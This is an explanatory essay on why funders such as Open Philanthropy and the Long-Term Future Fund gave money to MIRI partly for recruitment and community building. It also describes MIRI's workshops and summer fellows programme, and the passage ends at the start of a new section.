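# Recruitment and Community Building as Reasons for Funding MIRI

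## What does it mean to fund MIRI for something other than its research?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. For about a decade from 2013, its main work was technical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people. Some funders doubted that this research would help but gave money anyway, partly because MIRI brought people into AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent harm from AI, and helped create the community around it. This is a secondary rationale, meaning a reason to fund an organisation even if its main work turns out to have little value.

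### From movement to research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first goal was nearly the opposite of its present one. According to Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem and now calls alignment.

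According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation consisted only of Yudkowsky until 2004, and most of its effort went into outreach from 2006 until early 2013. As part of this outreach, Yudkowsky posted essays to the blog Overcoming Bias. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that these became seed material for LessWrong, a discussion site MIRI ran for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. MIRI also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of AI, from 2006 to 2012. Bourgon describes the main aim of these years as establishing communities and fields of inquiry. Building a following was therefore MIRI's main work from 2006 to 2012, rather than a secondary activity.

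(MIRI's account of itself has drifted since. In its fundraising appeal for 2025, MIRI (2025) gave technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. The older account is more detailed and closer to the events, and it is the better guide.)

The institute shed most of its outreach within about a year. In mid-2012 it spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit that taught techniques for clearer thinking and later ran workshops and fellowships with MIRI. In December Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, acquired the Summit. As part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name, and in January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced the new name and "a singular focus on research". MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) called the work the institute was leaving behind "movement-building".

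That April, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons in its strategy for the year for cutting back on outreach. More outreach might achieve little, and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were taking up the same task with more prestige than MIRI had. Research and recruitment were never wholly separate, though, because MIRI chose mathematics partly to attract recruits. It argued that a mathematician can quickly grasp a crisply stated problem and may want to work on it without thinking it socially important. When MIRI posted one draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

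The programme that grew out of this turn is called agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and remain reliable. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list its problems, which include how to reason well about mathematical statements that one lacks the means to settle and how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself. They take computer chess as a model for this research. In 1950, Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to build, so his account did not yield a practical player, but it supplied the concepts people need to judge whether a practical program should work.

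In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Bourgon quotes Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, as saying in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", and adds that the whole alignment field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires. From 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication. The next year its leadership decided to part ways with the Agent Foundations team, as *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports. MIRI now has a communications team and a governance team, and supports only a small amount of alignment research. An employee, speaking personally in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), defended the older work, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". Still, donors in the 2010s had reason to ask what a grant would be worth if the research failed.

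### The argument and its two parts

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case is short:

1. MIRI's activities bring capable people into AI safety and hold a community together.
2. Those people do valuable work whether or not MIRI's theory succeeds.
3. So a grant to MIRI can be worthwhile even if the research fails.

Much of the difficulty is in the claim that the recruits' work has value independently of the theory. Suppose a mathematician attends a MIRI workshop, joins the staff and spends ten years on agent foundations. If the theory fails, most of that work loses its value, and the recruit gives little support to the secondary rationale. A mathematician who attends the same workshop and then studies the safety of machine-learning systems at a university or company supports it more. The argument is therefore strongest for people MIRI recruited who went on to work elsewhere, or at least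 on something other than agent foundations.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that money given to MIRI pays for more recruiting or community building. A grant that only extends a theorist's contract may do neither. "Worthwhile" here means only that the grant is better than leaving the money unspent, and some other grant might do more good.

The reasoning is older than the agent foundations agenda. Daily Quiddity (2013), a blog that took its account from Wikipedia, reports James Miller's view that the institute more than justified its existence by spreading awareness of the risks, even if it had no prospect of creating friendly AI. Miller's argument is about awareness rather than recruitment, but it also justifies MIRI by something other than its research.

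Recruitment and community are separate benefits, although funders often mention them together. Recruitment brings people into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else. In principle, one can count these people and ask each of them what brought them in. Community building provides a hub where people who are already interested can meet, learn one another's vocabulary, hear about problems and jobs, and find someone willing to read a draft. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI called itself "a hub for Friendly AI research" and gave its workshops as the example.

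A hub can help research along without hiring anyone, as a decision theory workshop that the institute held in March 2010 shows. The workshop led to a mailing list, which MIRI's *2013 in Review* credits with much of the subsequent progress on the institute's favoured decision theories, "mostly via non-MIRI researchers". MIRI left most of this work out when it tallied its own research, because it had "enabled" the work without producing it. A count of new entrants would also miss it, because several of the participants were already working on the subject. Conversely, a popular book might recruit a hundred people without putting any of them in touch with each other.

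### Who was making the case?

By 2015 MIRI did not present itself as a recruiting organisation. Two prospective supporters had asked it, in effect, "why MIRI?" One, the quantitative trader Maxwell Fritz, accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on it. MIRI replied with *Assessing our past and potential impact*, which bases its case mainly on publications and influence on scholarly discussion. MIRI wrote there that in recent years it had moved from working mainly on "movement growth", with some forecasting, to being an organisation "that focuses solely on novel technical research".

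The same post shows that "solely" was too strong. MIRI listed "getting people interested in our research and our mission" among its most important accomplishments, and one of its goals for expansion was to recruit specialists from outside the existing community into careers in alignment. But it valued this recruiting as a way to get more alignment research done, and it was asking donors to believe in the research. The secondary rationale has to hold even if the research fails. To that extent, others made this case on MIRI's behalf, and it fitted awkwardly with MIRI's stated purpose.

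Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was one of those others. It was the largest institutional funder of AI safety in this period, and in 2016 it recommended a grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research.

### Gross results, added results and the next dollar

To see how much the secondary rationale is worth in a given case, suppose a nonprofit has held a summer course for 20 people, and a donor is considering paying for ten extra places next year.

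| | Course already held | Ten extra places |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Participants who go on to work in AI safety | 10 | 3 |
| Of these, people who would have done so anyway | 6 | 2 |
| Researchers the course adds | 4 | 1 |
| Cost per added researcher | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The nonprofit can truthfully advertise ten alumni in the field, which is the gross result. The counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course, is four people. The cost per researcher seems to be $20,000 using the gross figure, but is $50,000 using the counterfactual one.

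In practice nobody observes how many people would have entered the field anyway. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications to its research workshops in the first year of open applications, of which staff had so far judged 60 promising. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 were researchers with whom MIRI had had little or no earlier contact. Earlier contact doesn't show whether someone would have entered the field without MIRI. Someone new to MIRI may have been about to reach the subject another way, while someone MIRI already knew may owe their interest to the Summit or LessWrong, in which case MIRI's contribution came earlier. Attending a week-long workshop also doesn't establish that someone went on to a career in the field, and the same review reports that exposure to the research programme led to less independent work than its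 writer had hoped.

The $50,000 is also an average over a course that has already ended. A donor is concerned with marginal value, or what the next dollar adds. In the example, the next dollar adds only half as much, because the organisers gave the original places to the strongest applicants. But a course that turns away excellent people because it has too few beds, and whose teachers are already on salary, might do better with the next $100,000 than with the last $200,000. MIRI drew this distinction about its own outreach in 2013, when it wrote that past efforts had reached thousands of people and substantially widened its networks, but that it was "not clear that additional public outreach has high marginal value". A donor could therefore agree that the Summits were valuable and still decline to fund another.

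The four researchers whom the old course added are already at work, whatever the donor decides now. The donor may be grateful for them, and may think it right to reward good work after the fact or hope that such rewards encourage other people to attempt it. But past success is only evidence of what a new grant would achieve, and the evidence is good only to the extent that the next programme resembles the last. If the nonprofit drops the course and spends the $100,000 on research, the grant adds no researchers through the course, even though the old course added four.

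By the time MIRI received large institutional grants, it had handed rationality training to CFAR and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University. Part of the record that donors admired therefore belonged to activities it no longer ran, though it still held workshops. Open Philanthropy listed support "in recognition of" MIRI's earlier contributions separately from the effects it expected in future.

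The same difficulty arose after MIRI turned to public communication. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked what past projects showed about the team's ability to carry out future ones. The employee who answered could offer only a few general lessons, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had tried before, "which means it's hard to draw on the past". The employee did suggest that outsiders could judge a little of MIRI's ability to change course from the campaign for its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had also been a departure from its earlier work.

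## Which funders gave these reasons, and how much did they weigh?

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was interested in the people around MIRI long before it had any interest in funding the institute. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post for readers who had asked about MIRI, a GiveWell staff member wrote that the community was interesting partly because so many of its members thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. GiveWell did not recommend donating to MIRI in that post, and it again declined to recommend it in 2012.

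Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, posted a long critique of the institute to LessWrong in 2012. He found its case for its research wrong and poorly argued, and wrote that the research would most likely have no effect and would increase the danger if it had one. That left only secondary reasons to fund the institute, and Karnofsky did consider one. He noticed that the core staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and "rationality training" than with theory. He counted this against them because, in his view, such activities neither advanced the theory nor engaged "the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, AI that can outdo people at every kind of thinking.

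He allowed that the institute might be trying to make people more rational so that, over time, its mission would gain more and better supporters. In that case, he argued, someone needed to test whether its staff reasoned better than other people, and he saw no sign that they did. He would have accepted successful businesses or prestigious awards as evidence. He also warned donors against funding a group just because it was the only one working on their cause, and suggested that they save the money for better groups in the future.

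Karnofsky asked whether a community would help MIRI, but did not discuss whether its members might do useful work elsewhere. By September 2016 he had changed his mind about the cause. In an essay for Open Philanthropy he recalled that he used to see worry about advanced AI as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. He now thought the movement had been early to highlight an important issue. This change matters a lot to the secondary rationale, because recruiting people into a field is only as valuable as the field itself. A funder who once thought AI risk was a distraction and now thinks it is urgent has reason to value whoever drew people to the subject, even if the funder's opinion of MIRI's theorems stays the same.

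### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

By then Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. He and two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, had to decide what to do about MIRI, and they began with its research.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the five results it considered most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next person MIRI hired would add. All five results were in agent foundations. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematical statements, and one with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four of the results had been written up as papers. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided these so that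 two read each one, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The remaining result, logical induction, had not yet been written up, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter.

On the whole, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers thought the papers together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, led to transformative systems within 20 years.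 Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research the funder could support.

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and found most of the criticisms reasonable. Before the process began, it had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer conversations. Its main defence was that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, which none of the outside reviewers had seen.

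Open Philanthropy would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, if the verdict had been better. That was enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. Karnofsky and his colleagues thought they could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million. They chose the one that best signalled their view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding.

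### Why Open Philanthropy gave anything

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant were still about research. Open Philanthropy might have misjudged MIRI's agenda, since few people were qualified to assess it, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI's work might also improve, because most of its researchers were recent hires and some were starting on a second agenda closer to machine learning. A funder with only these reasons would be paying to keep the research going until the funder could judge it better.

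The reason closest to recruitment was that a grant would increase the supply of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety. Open Philanthropy added that MIRI generally did not draw such people away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. Counterfactual impact is the right thing to consider here, but Open Philanthropy gave no figures or examples to support its claim. The argument for increasing the supply of researchers also fits badly with the refusal of the larger grant. If more safety researchers were worth having whatever they worked on, the four to six whom MIRI wanted to hire were worth funding, yet Open Philanthropy declined to pay for them because it doubted the work they would do.

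MIRI's own plans point the same way. Nate Soares, then its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop raising money once MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. A budget of that size would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Anything more would go into prizes for solving open technical problems. In 2016, then, the next dollar for MIRI was mostly a dollar for its own researchers, and extra workshops were not on the list. (Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject, which would shrink the same supply.)

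Diversity of approach is harder to classify. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how likely catastrophic accidents were and how hard they would be to prevent. Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard methods could go wrong, and thought MIRI might be especially good at this. MIRI could provide this benefit even if agent foundations never produced a usable theory, but only if its researchers noticed real problems that other people missed. A funder who thought their judgement was poor could not rely on that.

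Another of Open Philanthropy's reasons was MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, which MIRI had been writing about publicly and in depth since 2001, when very few others were. The technical advisers and the people deciding on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support as a reward for its past work. Open Philanthropy did not report such agreement about any of its other reasons for giving.

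Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with having "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" a number of researchers and effective altruists who seemed to be doing useful work. Two Open Philanthropy grantees, CFAR and SPARC (a summer programme for mathematically talented secondary-school students), had received substantial early support from MIRI. This reason for funding MIRI was almost independent of its research, since none of these people or groups needed MIRI's theory to succeed. Open Philanthropy reasoned that because MIRI had done good that would have been hard to predict, it would probably do so again. The weakness of this inference is that nobody can say beforehand what the new benefit will be, or notice afterwards that it never came. MIRI had also already spun off CFAR, the best example of such a benefit, four years earlier.

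Open Philanthropy's remaining reasons were that MIRI shared its values, could put money to use on AI risk at once, and had given a lot of senior staff time to the review. GiveWell pays charities a "participation grant" for going through an evaluation, and MIRI's senior staff had spent several times as long as charities that receive one typically do. Open Philanthropy felt that MIRI had earned such a payment, though this alone would not have justified the full sum. It also expected to ask for much more of the staff's time.

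Open Philanthropy did not divide the $500,000 among these reasons. It did compare the sum with what it expected to give strong academic groups, and it warned readers not to conclude that MIRI's research was equally valuable. It explained that "other positive impact" from MIRI "contributes substantially to its overall value". This is the clearest statement by any large funder that the secondary rationale affected the size of a grant. Recruitment and community must have accounted for less than the full $500,000, because the grant also reflected the chance that the reviewers were wrong and the time MIRI had spent helping them.

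Open Philanthropy was less clear about renewal. It saw a strong chance of another grant the following year, but said it was unlikely to go on renewing MIRI's funding after two or three years without "a stronger case that its research is valuable". This implies that recruitment and community building could keep MIRI funded only for a while. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment in two years, which MIRI could pass with a better case for its existing research, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". The last option implies that recruitment and community building could keep MIRI funded indefinitely, provided that MIRI kept producing new benefits and did not rely on old ones.

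### What changed as the grants grew

The next grant, $3.75 million over three years, came in October 2017, sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to two developments. First, a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large sum would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

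Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not generally make a grant like this one, for $3.75 million, on the basis of a single review. The review counted because Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspectives and "history of work in this area". It did not list the supply of researchers, which had been a prominent reason in 2016. MIRI expected to spend the money mostly on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff.

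Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of the research. What had become more robust was the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can therefore doubt research and give anyway without using the secondary rationale at all. Suppose a funder gives a project a 5 percent chance of success and thinks that success would be worth $100 million. It expects the project to fail and should still be willing to pay up to $5 million for it. That is a long-shot bet on the research, and it is what Open Philanthropy described in 2017. A secondary rationale would give it a reason to pay even if the chance of success were zero. (In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected appeals to a tiny chance of success. A nontrivial chance is a different matter, though neither he nor Open Philanthropy put a number on it here.)

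The non-research reasons were much the same in 2017 as in 2016, so they can't easily explain why the yearly sum rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. They may still have played some part. If Open Philanthropy had valued MIRI's wider influence at more than it paid in 2016, but held back for fear of seeming to endorse the theory, then part of the increase was money it had already wanted to give. It arrived at the exact figure because it was now aiming to supply about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI noted in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the funder usually preferred to give no more than half, so that the organisations it supported stayed independent.

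In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant on top of this one. MIRI (2019) announced it as $2,112,500, and a top-up that November brought it to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists four planned activities that the grant would help support: alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. The last three bring in new people, and Open Philanthropy had not listed recruiting programmes for the earlier grants in this series. But MIRI could spend this general support as it chose, and the list doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the grant because of these programmes. For its reasons, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier accounts and said that it saw the basic pros and cons in much the same way. The 2019 page contains nothing like the deeper reassessment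 that Open Philanthropy had planned in 2016.

A committee set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If three members voted to give MIRI $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, MIRI would receive $3 million, whether the member who voted for $6 million admired the theory or cared only about the workshops. Averaging therefore removes the evidence needed to say how much recruitment and community weighed in 2019.

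Open Philanthropy's use of the committee suggests that these reasons carried some weight. It created the committee for some of its largest grantees "in the effective altruism community", so it was now judging MIRI partly as a member of that community, alongside groups that did no alignment research. It still filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also said it did not think it was giving these organisations as much oversight as it ideally would, and that it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations were. Anyone who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did therefore had reason to be cautious.

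Open Philanthropy gave its shortest explanation for the largest grant, $7,703,750, which it recommended in February 2020 (the date is from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*). In a few sentences, it mentioned "ongoing research and activities", referred to past write-ups for the pros and cons, and credited the committee with the figure. It no longer mentioned fellowships or workshops. About $1.46 million of the total was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership, and other funders made up the money.

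MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 one would bring in $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets. That is almost nine times the $500,000 of 2016, and the increase has two parts. MIRI's yearly budget had grown from about $2 million to about $7.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's share of it had grown from about a quarter to about 60 percent, past the half that it usually treated as a limit. The growth of the budget is the larger factor, though a funder that pays for half of a budget has helped to make it grow. MIRI said that the grants announced that spring put it in an unexpectedly good position "to grow and support our research team". If Open Philanthropy was mainly buying recruitment and community by then, neither party mentioned it. (It did pay for recruitment directly on another occasion, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI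 a separate $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk.)

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund within EA Funds, made four much smaller grants to MIRI. The largest was $488,994 from Beckstead, who already knew the case well. In July 2018 he explained that he was paying out the last of the money he managed, including $174,021 for CFAR (Beckstead 2018). For his opinion of each organisation he pointed to Open Philanthropy's write-ups, so this grant adds no independent judgement. He suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example through childcare or better electronics, because he thought a shortage of money held back their other work much less than it used to. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to the number of staff, with some extra for MIRI.

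New managers took over the fund and gave MIRI $40,000 that November. The only positive reasons they give in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) are that MIRI's research was one promising approach to alignment and that MIRI expected to find good uses for more money.

The fund's next grant came with much warmer praise for MIRI's wider influence. Oliver Habryka explained the grant in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). He worked on LessWrong and disclosed that this technically made him an employee of CFAR. He first compared MIRI's research to the attempts of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon to create fundamental theories of their subjects. He thought MIRI was making real progress, though he couldn't judge how fast. He was also impressed that the core staff had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status. He then called MIRI's other projects "some of the main reasons the x-risk community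 exists" (x-risk is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future). These projects included LessWrong, CFAR, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning known as the Sequences, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific thinking.

Despite this very high opinion of MIRI's past community building, Habryka recommended only $50,000. MIRI was already well funded, so he expected further money to achieve less there than elsewhere, but he was unsure. He suspected that a few organisations do far more good than the rest, and that the causes of their success, such as the staff and the choice of problem, stay the same as they grow. If so, the next dollar for an excellent, well-funded group may do more than the first dollar for an average one. But he doubted that he could tell which groups were excellent. Funders also learn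 more by spreading money around, and an organisation with too much of it may hire too fast or lose focus. He ended up "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money".

In the same round CFAR received $150,000, three times as much. Habryka thought its introductory workshops had spread good habits of argument through the community, made some people already working on existential risk much better at it, and turned passive members into people with close ties to others in the field. Only the last is recruitment, and he cared most about the habits of argument. He had serious doubts about CFAR's future, since all of its founders had left and the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops. But CFAR needed the money because it had cancelled its autumn fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute. Without a grant, there was a good chance it would have to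 lay off many of its staff.

Need explains the difference between the two grants better than a preference for funding community building at CFAR and research at MIRI. Habryka admired MIRI more but gave it less, because he thought MIRI would carry on much as before without his support and CFAR might not. He reasoned the same way about the workshops for programmers that the two organisations ran together. He liked them but expected MIRI to pay for them in any case, so a donation would affect them mainly by keeping CFAR's instructors employed.

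A year later the fund gave MIRI $100,000. Explaining the grant in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner called MIRI hard to evaluate, partly because it had chosen to keep much of its research private. She cited the team's record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory by *The Journal of Philosophy* as evidence of good work. She didn't mention the community. In the same round, the fund made recruitment part of its case for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address pressing problems. Matt Wage's case for giving it $100,000 included survey figures on how many people had first heard of effective altruism through it, and nobody at the fund had offered similar figures for MIRI.

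The fund doubled its grant in the year when its only stated reasons were research and staff quality. The sums are too small, and the two writers too different, to prove that the fund cared less about community. But the grants show that a funder's admiration for what MIRI had built poorly predicts how much it would give.

### The grants side by side

Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants total $14.6 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund's four total about $0.7 million. Only two of the eight, Open Philanthropy's in 2016 and the fund's in 2019, came with a developed argument based on MIRI's influence on people and groups outside its own research. These two total $550,000, less than 4 percent of the money. That share understates how much such reasons mattered, because Open Philanthropy referred back to them in 2019 and 2020, when it gave most of the money. It is not known how many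 committee members had them in mind when they voted.

Individual donors are even harder to assess. MIRI (2018) reported gifts of $1.01 million and $1.02 million from two anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Each gift was larger than the fund's four grants combined.

The table gives each funder's stated reasons, with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants under EA Funds.

| Grant | Amount | Research reasons | Other reasons |
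|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | $500,000 for one year | The negative review might be mistaken; newer work might be better | Supply of researchers; diversity of approach; early work on the alignment problem; people and groups MIRI had helped; shared values; readiness to use the money; staff time spent on the review |
| Open Philanthropy, October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive review of logical induction | Less worry about signalling endorsement; shared values, distinctive perspectives and history in the field |
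| Beckstead for EA Funds, August 2018 | $488,994 | Refers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups | Saving staff time; the same write-ups |
| EA Funds, November 2018 | $40,000 | One promising approach to alignment | None beyond MIRI's ability to use more money |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Refers to earlier write-ups | The same write-ups; fellowships, workshops and internships among planned activities |
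| EA Funds, April 2019 | $50,000 | Real progress on a fundamental theory | Projects that helped create the community; integrity and competence of staff; support from trusted funders |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Refers to earlier write-ups | The same write-ups |
| EA Funds, April 2020 | $100,000 | Team's record; recent hires; a paper in a leading philosophy journal | None |

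## What happened at MIRI's workshops and summer fellowships?

The fellowships and workshops that Open Philanthropy listed among MIRI's planned activities in 2019 grew out of a week-long experiment in November 2012, when four researchers worked together on an open problem about truth and probability in mathematical logic and found the main result of a later paper. MIRI was about to turn from outreach to research and decided to repeat the exercise with more people.

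### Research workshops

MIRI held five workshops on its open research problems in 2013. It wanted to find people to hire, show the problems to more researchers and make progress on them. The first, in April, lasted three weeks. Its 12 participants worked on as many problems as possible, partly so that MIRI could learn which of them were likely to contribute in future. Only five could stay throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had 8 to 13 participants. Each began with a day or two of tutorials, and then everyone worked on the problems together.

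Thirty-five researchers took part over the year. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were assistant professors or above, and nearly all were under 30. First-time participants gave a median score of 8.5 out of 10 for how happy they were that they had come. MIRI still wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and be better at writing up their own. It did not report what the workshops cost.

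Nate Soares went from reader to employee in under a year. In March 2013 MIRI had published a list of courses for mathematicians who wanted to work with it. Soares, then at Google, studied several of the textbooks on the list, and MIRI believed that he could not have attended a workshop that year otherwise. In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, Soares recalls that he went to his first workshop in December and that a job offer followed soon afterwards. He wrote a dozen papers in about a year as a research fellow and became executive director in mid-2015. The workshop had given MIRI a week to watch him work, and had given him a week to find out whether he liked it. (He adds little to the secondary rationale, though, because he went straight into agent foundations.)

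In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the long-term dangers of AI. MIRI had only three researchers at the time and expected a wave of interest. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says that MIRI set up six workshops that summer to "loosen our talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its style of research.

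Each of the six workshops lasted three days and introduced one topic from the agent foundations agenda. Three were about decision theory, two about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one can't yet settle, and one about how an agent can trust successors more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 9 to 11 people at each, including the same four staff members every time. The other 40 people each attended only one workshop in the series. They came from universities and from employers including Google, Ericsson and the Israel Defense Forces. At least five of them had attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI was evidently using the series mainly to meet new people.

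A three-day workshop could be enough to reveal talented researchers. At the first of these workshops, Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, proposed a conjecture about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Sam Eisenstat, then at Twitter, showed that both the conjecture and a revised version were false (MIRI 2016). MIRI hired Garrabrant that December, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists Eisenstat among that year's new researchers.

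MIRI later added workshops for people with a background in machine learning, to go with its second research agenda. It held four of these between August 2016 and April 2017, and the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* paid for part of the last one.

### The summer fellows

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) gave newcomers more time than the workshops did, and aimed to help mathematicians and computer scientists contribute to alignment research. CFAR first ran it for three weeks in July 2015, with MIRI as sponsor. The organisers thought of it late and at first made it conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. They went ahead because AI risk had become respectable enough to interest mathematicians who would have been hard to attract a year earlier.

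For the second course, MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) promised "a crash course on MIRI's active research projects" and a chance for staff to get to know potential collaborators. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that the 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. They spent four days learning CFAR's reasoning techniques, two days on MIRI's agenda and three days doing research together. They spent another three days practicing forecasting, talking individually with MIRI's researchers and planning later work. CFAR's techniques thus took up almost as much of the course as MIRI's mathematics. MIRI wrote that such courses had helped it find people to hire, but that their main purpose was training.

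MIRI and CFAR called the course the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2017 and 2018, then went back to the old name. The application numbers come from MIRI, the length of the 2018 course from *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, and the 2019 details from CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019).

| Year | Name | Length | Applications | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MSFP | 3 weeks | Unknown | At least 14 planned |
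| 2016 | MSFP | 16 days | Unknown | 14 |
| 2017 | AISFP | Unknown | 50 | 20 |
| 2018 | AISFP | 18 days | Over 170 | 30 |
| 2019 | MSFP | 14 days | Unknown | 31 |

In 2018 the organisers had room for fewer than one in five applicants, down from two in five in 2017. MIRI called the applicants "extremely strong", so funding more places might have been worthwhile. But places may have been limited by a shortage of instructors, which money can't fix quickly, and MIRI did not report how many of the rejected applicants it would have liked to take.

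The 2018 dates clashed with several major AI conferences, including ICML, one of the largest in machine learning. A reader of the announcement wrote that he would otherwise have been interested in attending. The organisers replied that academic calendars and staff availability had left them little choice. The clash would have mattered less to mathematicians, the course's main audience.

The course was free, as were food and lodging in the years for which the organisers described them. MIRI's reviews of 2015 and 2018 don't list the course's cost separately. By 2019 the course took place at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) asked participants to stay on site throughout and to have no large deadlines just afterwards. Two visitors, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, explained their own research agendas. This supports the secondary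 rationale, because fellows who learn only MIRI's mathematics have less to offer another employer.

### A colloquium and local groups

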